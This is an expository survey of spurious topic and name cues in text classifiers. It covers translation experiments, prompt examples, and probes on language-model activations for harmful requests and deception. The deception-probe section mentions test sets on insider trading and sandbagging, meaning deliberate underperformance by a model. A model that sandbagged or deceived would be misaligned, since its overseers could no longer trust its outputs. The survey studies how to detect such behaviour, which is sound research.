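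Singular proper nouns did not make the classifier less stable, even though they include the names of people and places. The feature is the number of proper nouns in a text, not which ones appear. News reports in this newspaper refer to people as "Mr.", "Ms." or "Dr.", which the tagger counts as singular proper nouns, and one or more names usually follow. Such titles make up a smaller share of the proper nouns in editorials, and a smaller share still in letters, on all three topics. The frequency of names was therefore a class-level signal in these genres, although an individual name may be a document-specific feature. Petrenz and Webber do not claim that the same parts of speech would be safe or harmful for other genres and topics.

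### Test texts without the familiar key phrases

Another way to test a classifier's reliance on particular words is to keep them out of the test texts. Sachan, Zaheer and Salakhutdinov (2018), in *Investigating the Working of Text Classifiers*, did this with film reviews and abstracts of scientific papers. They trained naive Bayes on each whole collection and selected the phrases of one to five words with the largest weights for each class, up to 1,500 per class for the reviews and 150 for the abstracts.

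Within each class, the researchers linked every key phrase to every document that contained it. Documents connected by a chain of shared phrases formed a group. The largest group became training data and the rest became test data, so the two sets had no key phrases in common, though most ordinary words still occurred in both. Among the phrases for artificial intelligence, for example, "reinforcement learning" occurred only in training abstracts and "bayesian networks" only in test abstracts. If this split left too few test documents, the researchers started again with fewer phrases.

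The researchers compared this split with a random one, using classifiers common at the time. The table gives the results for logistic regression and for a BiLSTM, a neural network that processes text in both directions.

| Collection | Logistic regression, random split | Logistic regression, no shared key phrases | BiLSTM, random split | BiLSTM, no shared key phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts (127 subjects) | 65.2% | 40.6% | 67.8% | 46.5% |
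| Film reviews (5 ratings) | 60.0% | 41.9% | 64.8% | 48.9% |
| Film reviews (positive or negative) | 90.5% | 80.6% | 91.4% | 83.1% |

These losses measure dependence on familiar phrases, whether or not the phrases are spurious. For example, "great movie" appears only in the training reviews, but it is a valid sign of praise. The test documents may also be harder to classify for other reasons. They are 12% to 16% shorter on average than the training documents, whereas the random splits show little difference in length. A document with many key phrases is also more likely to be connected to the largest group, so the test documents probably contain less clear evidence of their class.

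The BiLSTM's ability to use word order gave it only limited protection against changes in topic. Its accuracy fell by 8 to 21 points, compared with 10 to 25 for logistic regression.

### BERT and RoBERTa on 25 topics

Language models such as BERT are pretrained on text containing many words that never occur in the labelled documents, so they might classify texts on new topics more accurately. Roussinov and Sharoff (2023), in *BERT Goes Off-Topic*, tested this with BERT and RoBERTa, a later model of the same design, on six genres: argument, instruction, news, personal blogs, encyclopedia articles and product reviews.

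To control the topics, they built a topic model, a program that finds sets of words that tend to occur together and scores each document for each set. It found 25 topics, including sport, health and software, in 2.3 million web pages. For each topic, they built two training sets of equal size. The on-topic set contained the documents of each genre that scored highest for the topic, and the off-topic set contained those that scored lowest. The test set had 300 other on-topic documents per genre. They could then test two genre classifiers on texts about sport, for example, one trained on texts about sport and the other on texts about other topics.

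The following F1 scores, as percentages, are averages over the 25 topics.

| Training documents per genre | RoBERTa, on-topic | RoBERTa, off-topic | BERT, on-topic | BERT, off-topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 77.0 | 52.1 | 79.5 | 49.9 |
| 100 | 91.0 | 61.2 | 84.9 | 55.6 |
| 1,000 | 94.9 | 78.8 | 85.1 | 68.8 |

Roussinov and Sharoff describe the loss as 20 to 30 points. In these averages it is 25 to 30 points for the two smaller training sets and about 16 for the largest. More training data narrows the gap, but slowly. RoBERTa needed 1,000 off-topic documents per genre to do about as well as it did with 30 on-topic ones.

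The size of the drop varied widely between topics. With 1,000 documents per genre, RoBERTa's score fell by only 2 points for geography (97.3 to 95.3) but by almost 34 for software (96.0 to 62.3). The researchers could not identify what makes a topic easy or hard to transfer to.

Some of the gap comes from unfamiliar vocabulary and some from misleading associations between topic words and genres. In an on-topic training set, all six genres are about the same subject, so topic words do little to distinguish them. In an off-topic set, each genre keeps the other topics common in its source. The comparison uses documents at the two ends of the topic scale, so a classifier trained on a collection with a few texts on the new topic should lose less accuracy.

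On the other hand, the measured accuracy may be too high because each genre came from a single source. All the reviews were from Amazon, for example, and all the encyclopedia articles from Wikipedia. Roussinov and Sharoff removed numbers and punctuation and used a randomly placed window of 1,000 characters from each text, which hides some traces of the source but not its usual wording. Since the test texts came from the same six sources, a classifier could still use that wording after the topic changed, and it might do worse on reviews from another website.

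Roussinov and Sharoff tried to reduce the loss of accuracy by training on synthetic texts about the missing topic, but the gains were modest on average. They also found that ChatGPT was less accurate when the topic changed. *Controlling Out-of-Domain Gaps in LLMs for Genre Classification and Generated Text Detection* (2024) extends their method to other models that classify from examples in a prompt.

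### Recent results for fake news and machine-written text

BERT and RoBERTa are small by current standards, but developers still use models of this type as classifiers, and recent experiments show similar losses of accuracy. In *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained RoBERTa to label academic texts as human-written, machine-written or mixed. It classified 93.7% of the test texts correctly when they came from familiar domains (subject areas or types of writing). Accuracy was 92.7% on texts from an unfamiliar text generator but 72.7% on texts from an unfamiliar domain. A new domain therefore reduced accuracy far more than a new generator did, although the generator is much closer to what the classifier should detect.

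In another experiment, a detector was trained on nine of ten domains and tested on the tenth, with the same generators throughout. Whichever domain was held out, the detector performed well below its usual level. It labeled many human-written texts from the new domain as machine-written with near certainty, so its confidence scores could not be used to spot these errors.

A topic-shift test can also overstate the effect of new topics if the proportion of each class changes too. Verma (2026) found this in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, using a collection of real and fake news in which all the real articles came from one news agency. Verma trained a linear classifier on articles with certain subject labels and tested it on articles with others. The F1 score for fake news was 0.991 on a random split and 0.807 on new subjects, but the share of fake articles had also fallen from 46% to 12%.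 When fakes are rarer, false alarms make up a larger share of the flagged articles even if the classifier wrongly flags real articles at the same rate. This lowers precision and therefore F1.

Verma corrected for this by discarding real articles at random until fakes again made up 46% of the test set. The F1 score rose to 0.943, so the change in class balance explains most of the original fall. The rest is a real decline in performance, because the classifier wrongly flagged about 0.6% of real articles on the random split and about 5.5% on the new subjects, and neither rate depends on the proportion of fakes in the test set.

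In this collection, DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, was more accurate than the linear classifier on the random split, with an F1 score of 0.999. On the new subjects, with the class balance corrected, it scored 0.689, much lower than the linear classifier. The subject labels also partly reflect different publications, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of topic from that of source.

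### A measure of content overlap

In collections like these, a change of topic usually brings other changes with it. Translations of one book avoid this problem because they express the same content in different words. Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Style or Content?*, trained classifiers to recognise which English translation of the Bible a passage came from. They varied how much of the content the translations had in common and measured it with the overlap

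α = 1 − *I*(*C*;*S*) / *H*(*S*),

where *C* is the identity of the passage and *S* is its style label, here the translation.

*H*(*S*) is the entropy of the label, a measure of uncertainty in bits. If each label *s* has probability *P*(*s*), then *H*(*S*) = −Σ *P*(*s*) log₂ *P*(*s*). Two equally common labels have an entropy of 1 bit, which is the information in the answer to one yes-or-no question. Five equally common labels have an entropy of about 2.32 bits.

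*I*(*C*;*S*), the mutual information between passage and label, is the average number of bits by which uncertainty about the label falls when we learn which passage the text contains. It equals *H*(*S*) − *H*(*S*|*C*), where *H*(*S*|*C*) is the average uncertainty that remains. Substituting this into the definition of α gives α = *H*(*S*|*C*) / *H*(*S*), so α is the share of the uncertainty about the label that remains once the passage is known. Dividing by *H*(*S*) keeps α between 0 and 1 for any number of styles.

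For example, suppose two translations each supply ten passages, six of which appear in both. The collection then contains 20 texts.

- Twelve texts contain a shared passage. Someone who knows the passage still has to guess between two translations, so 1 bit of uncertainty remains.
- Eight texts contain an exclusive passage, which identifies the translation with certainty and leaves 0 bits.

The average remaining uncertainty is (12 × 1 + 8 × 0) / 20 = 0.6 bits. The labels have an entropy of 1 bit, so the mutual information is 0.4 bits and α = 1 − 0.4/1 = 0.6. This overlap equals the fraction of each translation's passages that are shared. A reader who knew nothing about style but remembered where every passage belonged would be right about 8 texts and, on average, half of the other 12, for an accuracy of 70%. The same reader's accuracy would be 100% at α = 0 and, on average, 50% at α = 1.

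### Bible translations at different overlaps

Liu and colleagues used passages of five consecutive verses and removed those with identical wording in all the translations. They also left out translations that were too easy to recognise or almost identical to another. Their experiments with two styles used the American Standard Version of 1901 and the Darby Bible of 1890. They trained RoBERTa at six overlaps and tested each model at all six, keeping the total number of texts the same at every overlap. The table gives averages over three training runs.

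| Overlap α in training | Accuracy at the same overlap | Accuracy at α = 0 | Accuracy at α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.9% | 94.9% | 55.3% |
| 0.2 | 94.7% | 88.5% | 65.4% |
| 0.4 | 91.5% | 84.2% | 75.5% |
| 0.6 | 89.5% | 84.8% | 81.8% |
| 0.8 | 87.8% | 85.6% | 86.7% |
| 1 | 86.7% | 87.4% | 86.7% |

The model trained at α = 0 has the highest score in its matched test and the lowest at α = 1, where it does little better than guessing. The model trained at α = 1 gets 86.7% on that same test and between 85.9% and 88.6% across all six overlaps. RoBERTa could therefore learn the difference in style, but it learned very little of it when content was enough to predict the label.

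Partial overlap also improved accuracy. The model trained on translations that shared two fifths of their passages (α = 0.4) was 20 points more accurate on fully shared content than the model trained at α = 0.

### Memorised passages or learned topics

Accuracy could have fallen from 94.9% to 55.3% because the model had memorised which translation each passage came from, or because it had learned that certain topics and names go with one translation. Liu and colleagues assigned 80% of the passages to training, 10% to validation and 10% to testing, with no passage in more than one set. This rules out simple memorisation, because the model never trained on any translation of a test passage.

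Something about the content of new passages must therefore have predicted the translation at α = 0. If the researchers had distributed the exclusive passages at random, both translations would have covered the same mixture of subjects, and the model should have scored about equally well at α = 0 and α = 1.

According to the paper's appendix, the exclusive passages were "assigned sequentially". If they were assigned in the Bible's own order, then at α = 0 one translation supplied roughly Genesis to the Psalms and the other supplied the rest, including the whole New Testament. "Moses" would then indicate the first translation and "Jesus" the second, in the test passages as well as in training.

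The scores at intermediate overlaps support this explanation. At α = 0.4, each translation's exclusive passages make up 30% of the full sequence. The American Standard Version's would come first and the Darby Bible's next. A classifier trained at α = 0 to split the sequence at its midpoint would correctly classify all of the first group but only a third of the second, which is 30% + 10% = 40% of the texts. It would also get half of the remaining 40% right by chance, for a total of 60%. The same calculation for the other overlaps gives the following figures.

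| Overlap α in the test | Expected from position in the Bible alone | Actual accuracy of the model trained at α = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 94.9% |
| 0.2 | 80% | 82.2% |
| 0.4 | 60% | 63.8% |
| 0.6 | 50% | 56.2% |
| 0.8 | 50% | 55.1% |
| 1 | 50% | 55.3% |

The expected and actual accuracies differ by at most about 6 points. If the content cues had only become rarer, without any moving to the other translation, the expected accuracy would have been 80% at α = 0.4 and 70% at α = 0.6, well above the actual scores. The drop very probably comes from learned topics and names. This also means that the intermediate tests both made content less informative and moved some of it to the other translation, much as Petrenz and Webber did with their newspaper topics.

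Some of the words a classifier learns may be specific to a small part of a document. Consecutive passages often tell the same story, so a test passage may share the name of a minor figure with a training passage from the same chapter. This can happen even when each passage is assigned entirely to either the training set or the test set.

With three to five translations, the models trained at α = 0 scored between 96.0% and 97.6% in matched tests and between 52.1% and 68.8% at α = 1. The scores at α = 1 are well above guessing, so the models had learned some style. The 68.8% was for three translations, the third of which was the World English Bible, a recent version in modern English. A model that always recognised this version and guessed between the other two would score 66.7%. Training at α = 0 may therefore have taught the model the obvious difference in style between the World English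 Bible and the other two translations, but not the subtle difference between those two.

### What translations can and cannot show

Parallel translations let an experiment vary content while the styles, the number of texts and the model stay the same. The Bible experiment is therefore stronger evidence about the cause of the loss of accuracy than the experiments with news or web texts. It also tests a case where the intended signal is weak, because the two translations differ in small choices of wording. When the intended signal is as strong as "boring" in a film review, a classifier needs topic words less and should lose less accuracy when they change.

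The experiment used one model and one book, and Liu and colleagues note that it does not represent differences in authorship, genre or social media style. Genre would be particularly hard to study this way, because a recipe and a review rarely have the same content.

Their measure is also difficult to apply directly to an ordinary collection. If every text occurs only once, its identity determines its label, so α is 0 however well the topics are mixed. An analyst can use topics in place of passages. In Petrenz and Webber's training set, the topic determines the genre, so α is still 0. In their exchanged test set, each topic leaves two equally likely genres, or 1 bit of uncertainty out of log₂ 3 = 1.58, so α is about 0.63. Yet a classifier that relied only on the link between topic and genre in the training set would get every article in that test set wrong. The measure captures how strongly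 topics predict labels within one set of texts, but not whether they predict the same labels in another set.

### How content fades during training

Liu and colleagues also examined how much information about the passage remained inside each model. Just before it chooses a translation, the model represents the text as a list of 256 numbers. The researchers left the trained classifier unchanged and collected these lists for the same passages in two translations. They then trained a linear conversion for each translation to bring versions of the same passage close together and move versions of different passages far apart. To test the result, they took passages in one translation and found the closest text to each in the other. The score is the share of passages for which the closest text was the same passage.

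The score was above 70% for the models trained at α = 0, fell steadily as the training overlap increased, and was below 10% at α = 1. It declined in the same way for two translations that none of the classifiers had seen in training. The probe can show only that content is recoverable, not that the classifier uses it, but the accuracy tests provide separate evidence that it does at low overlaps.

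The researchers repeated the probe at intervals during training. At the start, all the models had similarly high scores, because RoBERTa already represents content after its original training on ordinary text. The scores then gradually separated. After 20 of the 50 passes through the training data, the model trained at α = 1 scored below 20%, while the one trained at α = 0 still scored above 80%. The model therefore lost content information only when the training texts made it useless for predicting the label.

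## Language models as classifiers: examples in prompts and probes on activations

Training changed RoBERTa's weights in the Bible experiment, but developers can turn a much larger language model into a classifier without changing its weights. They either put a few labelled examples in its prompt or train a small classifier on its activations. In both cases the labelled texts come from particular sources and cover particular topics, so names and topic words can mislead these classifiers too.

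### Choosing a label from examples in a prompt

A prompt is the text that a language model receives as input. For classification, it contains several texts with their labels, followed by a new text whose label is missing. The model computes a probability for every possible continuation, and the program takes the most probable label:

predicted label = the *y* for which *P*(*y* | examples, new text) is largest.

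Giving a language model labelled examples in its prompt is called in-context learning. The examples affect the answer only as part of the text that the model continues, but the effect can be large. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B averaged 69.5% accuracy over eight tasks with no examples, 79.3% with eight correctly labelled examples, and 52.8% with eight examples whose labels were systematically wrong. In *In-Context Fixation*, Liu (2026) gave six small models eight examples that all had the same label, then tested the models on texts from the other class. Accuracy was 12% or less, compared with 51% to 86% when the examples had balanced labels.

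A few examples rarely show what the labels mean. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) describe a prompt that labels favourable film reviews 1 and unfavourable restaurant reviews 0. The label could stand for sentiment or for topic. They tested which rule a model follows by giving it texts for which the two rules give opposite labels, such as favourable restaurant reviews.

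With 16 examples per prompt, two versions of GPT-3 generally classified reviews by sentiment rather than by topic, length or the presence of a word like "food". But when the labels on online comments could equally well stand for toxicity or for the gender, religion or race mentioned, neither version clearly favoured toxicity as the basis for classification. A model may therefore be more likely to classify by topic when the intended distinction is less obvious to it than the one between positive and negative sentiment.

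When there are only a few examples, a property unrelated to the class can separate the classes perfectly by chance, as rare words can in a training set. Topic will separate them much more often if each class comes from a single source and the sources tend to cover different subjects.

Two other studies found that models use such accidental rules. In *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models* (2023), models given examples in which texts about food were mostly positive then mislabeled some other texts about food as positive. *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners* (2023) reports that a misleading cue can affect a model even if it appears only once in the examples, and that larger models were more likely to use such cues.

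### Genre and machine-written text with off-topic examples

In *Controlling Out-of-Domain Gaps in LLMs for Genre Classification and Generated Text Detection*, Roussinov, Sharoff and Puchnina measured the effect of topic on commercial models that were current in 2024. They reused the 25 topics and the on-topic and off-topic documents from the earlier experiment with BERT and RoBERTa. For each topic, they picked two genres at random and gave the model prompts with five examples each and ten test texts about the topic, five from each genre, for a total of 250 test texts.

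The prompts called the genres only "Class 1" and "Class 2". In one prompt for the topic of entertainment, the off-topic examples included a review of a book about hiking and a personal account of a small child with a hurt arm. One of the texts to classify was a review of a reggae album.

The second task was to tell human-written text from machine-written text. Claude 3 Sonnet wrote a counterpart to each human text, on the same topic and in the same style. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

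| Task and model | On-topic examples, basic prompt | Off-topic examples, basic prompt | Off-topic, simple control | Off-topic, detailed control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genre: GPT-4o | 90.4 | 68.8 | 70.0 | 76.0 |
| Genre: Claude 3 Opus | 85.6 | 72.0 | 77.2 | 78.4 |
| Genre: Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.4 | 75.6 | 81.6 | 82.0 |
| Genre: Claude 3.5 Haiku | 79.6 | 70.8 | 69.6 | 72.0 |
| Genre: Claude 3 Sonnet | 75.6 | 64.4 | 65.6 | 66.0 |
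| Genre: GPT-3.5 | 71.2 | 60.8 | 62.8 | 63.2 |
| Machine-written: GPT-4o | 82.8 | 65.2 | 68.4 | 85.2 |
| Machine-written: Claude 3.5 Haiku | 87.6 | 73.2 | 76.4 | 82.0 |
| Machine-written: Claude 3 Sonnet | 77.2 | 68.4 | 69.2 | 76.4 |
| Machine-written: GPT-3.5 | 64.8 | 64.8 | 67.2 | 66.0 |

Off-topic examples lowered accuracy in every row except the last. In the genre task, they let the model mistake a source's usual topics for the genre. That explanation fits the second task less well, because each machine-written text had the same topic as its human original. The signs of machine writing may instead differ by topic.

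### Three prompts and an ablation

The three prompts differ in how much they restrict the evidence the model may use. For genre, the basic prompt asks the model to list at least three criteria that distinguish the two classes and then apply them. The simple control prompt adds that the criteria must concern genre, or writing style, and not topic or length. The detailed control prompt adds a list of features to consider, including formality, sentence structure, purpose, first or second person, and references to studies. It also tells the model not to use topic, and it lists about twenty fields, such as travel and religion, that the criteria must not mention.

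The prompts for machine-written text are shorter. The basic prompt only asks for a classification, and simple control adds a sentence telling the model not to use the topic. Detailed control repeats the ban more emphatically, extends it to length, and names the same kinds of fields, but lists no features of style. Detailed control raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 68.4% to 85.2%.

Roussinov, Sharoff and Puchnina report on-topic accuracy only for the basic prompt, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from ignoring topics. The detailed prompt might also help when the examples are on-topic. GPT-4o's accuracy with the detailed prompt and off-topic examples is 85.2%, slightly above its 82.8% with the basic prompt and on-topic examples, which hints at a more general benefit.

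In an ablation, the researchers removed parts of the detailed prompt to see which of them mattered. GPT-4o's accuracy on genre fell from 76.0% to 72.8% without the list of genre features, to 74.4% without the definition of topical features, and to 75.2% with only half of the genre features. The researchers also had GPT-4o paraphrase the prompts three times. Accuracy stayed between 75.6% and 76.4% for the detailed prompt and between 67.6% and 68.4% for the basic one, so the detailed prompt's advantage did not depend on exact wording.

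### Which differences exceed the sampling error

Another sample of 250 texts would give somewhat different percentages. If a model's true accuracy is *p* and the texts are independent, the standard error of the measured accuracy is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/250). This is 2.9 percentage points at 68.8% and 1.9 points at 90.4%. For the difference between two independent accuracies, the standard error is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. Chance alone would seldom produce a difference of more than about two standard errors.

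| GPT-4o comparison | Difference (points) | Standard error | Difference divided by standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genre: on-topic or off-topic examples | 21.6 | 3.5 | 6.2 |
| Genre: basic or detailed prompt | 7.2 | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| Genre: detailed prompt with or without feature list | 3.2 | 3.9 | 0.8 |
| Machine-written: on-topic or off-topic examples | 17.6 | 3.8 | 4.6 |
| Machine-written: basic or detailed prompt | 20.0 | 3.8 | 5.3 |

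By this calculation, the drop with off-topic examples is well established, and it also exceeds two standard errors for every other model that had a drop. The detailed prompt's benefit for GPT-4o on machine-written text exceeds two standard errors as well. For genre, all six models improved with the detailed prompt, but none by more than two standard errors. The ablation differences are much too small to rank the parts of the prompt.

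The calculation is too strict in one respect, because all the prompts were tested on the same texts. McNemar's test accounts for this by using only the texts classified correctly with exactly one of the two prompts being compared. GPT-4o's gain of 7.2 points on genre is a net gain of 18 texts, which would be significant on this test if at most 84 texts changed between right and wrong. The researchers report a significant McNemar result for the drop with off-topic examples, but none for the gain from the detailed prompt.

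In another respect, the calculation understates the standard errors. The ten texts on a topic shared the same examples, so one misleading example could affect all of them. If errors within a topic had a correlation of 0.1, the standard errors would grow by a factor of √(1 + 9 × 0.1), or about 1.4. GPT-4o's drop of 21.6 points would still be about 4.5 standard errors.

### Tests on newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated this 25-topic experiment on newer models, so the size of the drop in today's leading models is unknown. But examples can still mislead open-weight models. Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, tested models up to Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4. They gave the models 32 examples of positive and negative sentences, then replaced some with negated versions such as "I can't say this film is wonderful", changing the labels to match. Every example was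 correctly labelled, but accuracy on ordinary sentences fell, in some cases below the level with no examples. This experiment changed the wording of the examples, not their topic.

*Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (Mishra, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) studied prompts that contain the labelled texts most similar to the one being classified. On reports of political violence in Pakistan, 20 such examples raised Mistral-7B's F1 score from 0.548 to 0.774, while randomly chosen examples lowered F1 in all 12 comparisons. The researchers then removed the language model and took the most common label among the similar examples. On the two tasks with substantial gains, this vote gave 74% to 93% of the improvement. When they changed the labels of the similar examples, the model's answers shifted towards the new labels.

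In these political texts, the subject often helps define the class, so it makes sense to follow the labels of similar examples. In a genre task, the most similar examples might share the topic but not the genre, and following their labels would cause errors.

Mishra and colleagues also swapped the labels' written definitions. On reports of protests, Mistral-7B's answers matched the new definitions about 11% of the time and the original meanings about 56% of the time. A small model that follows written definitions so rarely might also respond weakly to a prompt that tells it not to use topic.

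### How a probe works

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a language model's activations, the numbers that the model computes as it processes a text. They run each labelled text through the model and record the activations at one layer, leaving the model unchanged. A linear probe scores a text as a bag-of-words classifier does, but uses activations instead of word counts, and flags the text if the score exceeds a threshold. Because the model computes the activations anyway, checking for harmful requests or deceptive answers with a probe takes little extra compute.

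Activations carry information about a text's topic, wording and format as well as its meaning, so a probe can learn any of these. *Beyond Tokens in Language Models* (Benito-Rodriguez, Nasufi and colleagues, 2025) predicted the genre of a text from the activations of Mistral-7B, with F1 scores of up to 98% on one dataset and 71% on another. Where genres differ in topic, a probe could also score highly by learning only the topics.

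### Probes for harmful requests

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. In each experiment, the harmless requests came from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions, and the harmful ones came from a single other collection. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out texts from the same two collections. The researchers then tested them on Dolly, which contains only harmless requests, and on HarmBench and AdvBench, which contain only harmful ones.

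| Model | Harmful training data | Same collections | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.5% | 86.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 94.2% | 7.5% | 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6% | 87.6% | 21.0% | 36.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 94.8% | 2.5% | 6.9% |

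The probes missed most harmful requests from new collections, but the models themselves could identify them, since three smaller models from the same families classified at least 96.5% of the HarmBench requests correctly when asked whether the requests were harmful.

Several further experiments suggest that the probes had learned wording. A naive Bayes classifier using only words and short phrases mostly exceeded 95% accuracy within the same collections. Probes on the first layer, which is close to the individual words, reached 94% to 98% accuracy. The probes also wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as how to kill a Python process.

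In the most direct test, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful words in requests but keep the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe on Llama-3.1-8B, trained on Alpaca and AdvBench, still flagged 79% of the altered AdvBench requests as harmful, but only 4% after GPT-4o had also rephrased them. The form of the requests was therefore enough to trigger the probe. However, GPT-4o had been told to use similar-sounding replacements, which made some requests odd, so rephrasing may have removed this oddness as well as the typical form.

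### Missed requests and preserved rankings

Detection rates close to zero can make a probe look worse than it is. Suppose a probe flags requests that score above 0, and in a new collection all harmful requests score −2 and all harmless ones −5. The probe detects none of the harmful requests, but it ranks them all above the harmless ones, so lowering the threshold to −3 would separate the two groups perfectly. The AUC measures this ranking as the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

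*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) reports a smaller loss with this measure. Probes on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUC of 0.996 when test texts came from the same 18 datasets as the training texts, and 0.912 when they came from a dataset left out of training. Across four models, the loss was between 8.0 and 16.5 points. Six of the datasets contained only malicious texts and five only harmless ones, so a probe could often get the label right by recognising the dataset. A separate classifier identified the dataset from the activations with up to 96.6% accuracy.

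Fomin looked for features that depend on particular datasets by retraining the probe without each dataset in turn and dividing each feature's new weight by its original weight. Of the 50 most heavily weighted features, 28% in the Llama probe and 44% in the other model's probe had a ratio of 0.5 or less in at least one retraining. Yet removing the 14 such features from the Llama probe lowered its AUC by only 0.1 points, because other features carried the same information. Fomin therefore does not claim that these features caused the loss.

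David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, report more encouraging results when probes are judged by how well they rank requests. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUC of about 0.81 on HarmBench, which was left out of training. Fomin had detected only 42.8% of HarmBench requests with a similar probe on the same model at the default threshold. The AUC rose to about 0.91 when David and Fomin added an instruction to classify the request and read the activations after it. The gain for this model averaged 3.8 points across datasets, and it was almost as large when the instruction called the classes only "A" and "B". David and Fomin do not claim that the improved probe detects harmfulness itself.

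### Probes for deception

Deception probes can also lose accuracy in new settings. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B activations from role-play scenarios. Its AUC was 0.874 and 0.706 on two datasets about insider trading, and 0.606 on one about sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). Probes trained on the target datasets reached 0.87 to 0.95, so the activations contained the necessary information.

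The researchers then restricted the role-play probe to a few of the main directions in which the activations varied. With 8 to 15 directions chosen using labelled target texts, it did nearly as well as the probes trained on the two harder targets. When a language model instead chose 19 directions from descriptions of what they seemed to represent, without target data, the AUC rose from 0.706 to 0.881 on one insider-trading dataset but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on sandbagging. The directions that the original probe weighted most heavily seemed to represent surface features of the role-play texts.

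By contrast, *Rift* (2026) reports perfect transfer between topics. Probes trained on lies about geography, science or history had an AUC of 1.000 on each of the other two topics. These probes can't have depended on words from one topic, but all the texts followed a common template. The researchers acknowledge that the probes may have learned that template, which would also have let them transfer between topics.

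A deception probe can also transfer poorly without relying on spurious features, because "deception" may cover several different things. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared probes for 16 types of deception, such as evasion and forgery, on artificial texts of each type. The matching probe beat a general baseline probe for 12 of the 16 types. A probe trained on one type may therefore miss another even if it has learned a genuine sign of the first.

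## Why random test splits miss the problem, and splits that expose it

The probes for harmful requests were more than 98% accurate on held-out texts from their training collections, yet they missed most harmful requests from other collections. Developers who tested only on the held-out texts would not have noticed this failure. Held-out texts usually come from a random split, in which developers shuffle their labelled texts and set some aside, often 20%, for testing.

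### What a random split preserves

Suppose a name occurs in *n* texts of a collection, and a share *p* of these texts belong to class A. A random split doesn't depend on words or labels, so on average the share is *p* in both the training and test sets. Training gives the name a weight that fits *p*, and the same weight produces correct answers on the test texts. If *p* is high only because one person wrote most of the *n* texts, the test score doesn't show this. By contrast, words that match a class by luck lower the score even on a random test set.

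A name can raise the test score only if it also occurs in the training set. If *n* texts contain the name and each text independently goes into the test set with probability *t*, the probability that a test text with the name has at least one other such text in the training set is 1 − *t*^(*n*−1). With *t* = 0.2, this is 80% for a name in two texts, 96% for three and 99.8% for five.

Repeating the random split does not fix this problem. In tenfold cross-validation, developers divide the texts at random into ten parts and test on each part after training on the other nine. All ten scores are inflated for the same reason, so averaging them gives a more precise estimate that is still too high.

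### Ten novels cut into passages

Suppose developers want a classifier to distinguish passages from crime novels from passages from romances. They have five novels of each kind and cut each novel into 20 passages. Each novel has a main character with a different name, which occurs in 12 of its 20 passages. A classifier that used only wording typical of the genre would get 70% of passages right, both among those that contain the name and among those that don't.

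The developers shuffle the 200 passages, using 160 for training and 40 for testing. On average, 16 passages from each novel go into training and four into the test set, so nearly every name in the test set also occurs in training. A classifier that uses only names correctly labels the 60% of test passages that contain one. It guesses on the other 40% and gets half of them right, for a total accuracy of 80%.

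A grouped split keeps all texts from one document, author, source or topic together in either the training set or the test set. Here, the developers train on eight whole novels and test on the other two, one of each kind. The names in the test novels don't appear in the training novels, so a classifier that relies only on names does no better than chance.

| What the classifier uses | Accuracy, shuffled passages | Accuracy, whole novels kept together |
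|---|---|---|
| Names only | 80% | 50% |
| Genre wording only | 70% | 70% |
| Names where it knows them, genre wording elsewhere | 88% | 70% |

The names-only classifier beats the one that learned something about genre on shuffled passages but loses to it on new novels. In practice, the classifier in the last row would probably score below 70% on new novels, because it can already predict the training labels from names and so puts less weight on genre words, just as "keith" reduced the weight on "atheists".

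If the developers labeled each novel crime or romance by coin toss, the names-only classifier would still score 80% on shuffled passages.

The grouped split makes the estimate less precise. If the 40 test passages were independent, an accuracy of 70% would have a standard error of 7.2 percentage points. But they come from only two novels. If errors within a novel have a correlation of 0.1, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + 19 × 0.1), or 1.7, to about 12 points. Developers can reduce the standard error to about 5.5 points by repeating the procedure until every novel has been in the test set once.

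Each test split should hold out one novel of each kind. Holding out a single crime novel leaves four crime novels and five romances for training. A classifier that had learned only which class is more common would then call every test passage a romance and score 0%. It would also score 0% whenever the test novel was a romance.

### Choosing what to keep together

Splitting by document is enough for the novels if each has a different author. In most collections, documents also share authors, sources, topics or dates, and a grouped split prevents overlap between the training and test sets only in the attributes that the developers group by.

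| Texts kept together | Reliance it can reveal | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Document | names and subject of one document | few independent test cases |
| Author | signatures, habits, favourite subjects | may be impossible if a few authors wrote most of a class |
| Source | house style, page layout, regular bylines | uneven class sizes, results that depend on which sources are held out |
| Topic | topic words | requires topic labels, and topics may overlap |
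| Time period | names and events in the news | requires dates and a long enough collection |

Splitting by source also separates authors, provided that they do not write for several sources, but splitting by time does not. The newsgroup test posts are all later than the training posts, yet the names of regular posters still helped the classifier because the same people kept posting. A time split is also less useful when the collection covers a short period. *Examining Temporal Bias in Abusive Language Detection* (2023) describes two widely used collections of abusive tweets, one covering 33 months and the other only ten days, which is too short for most topics to change.

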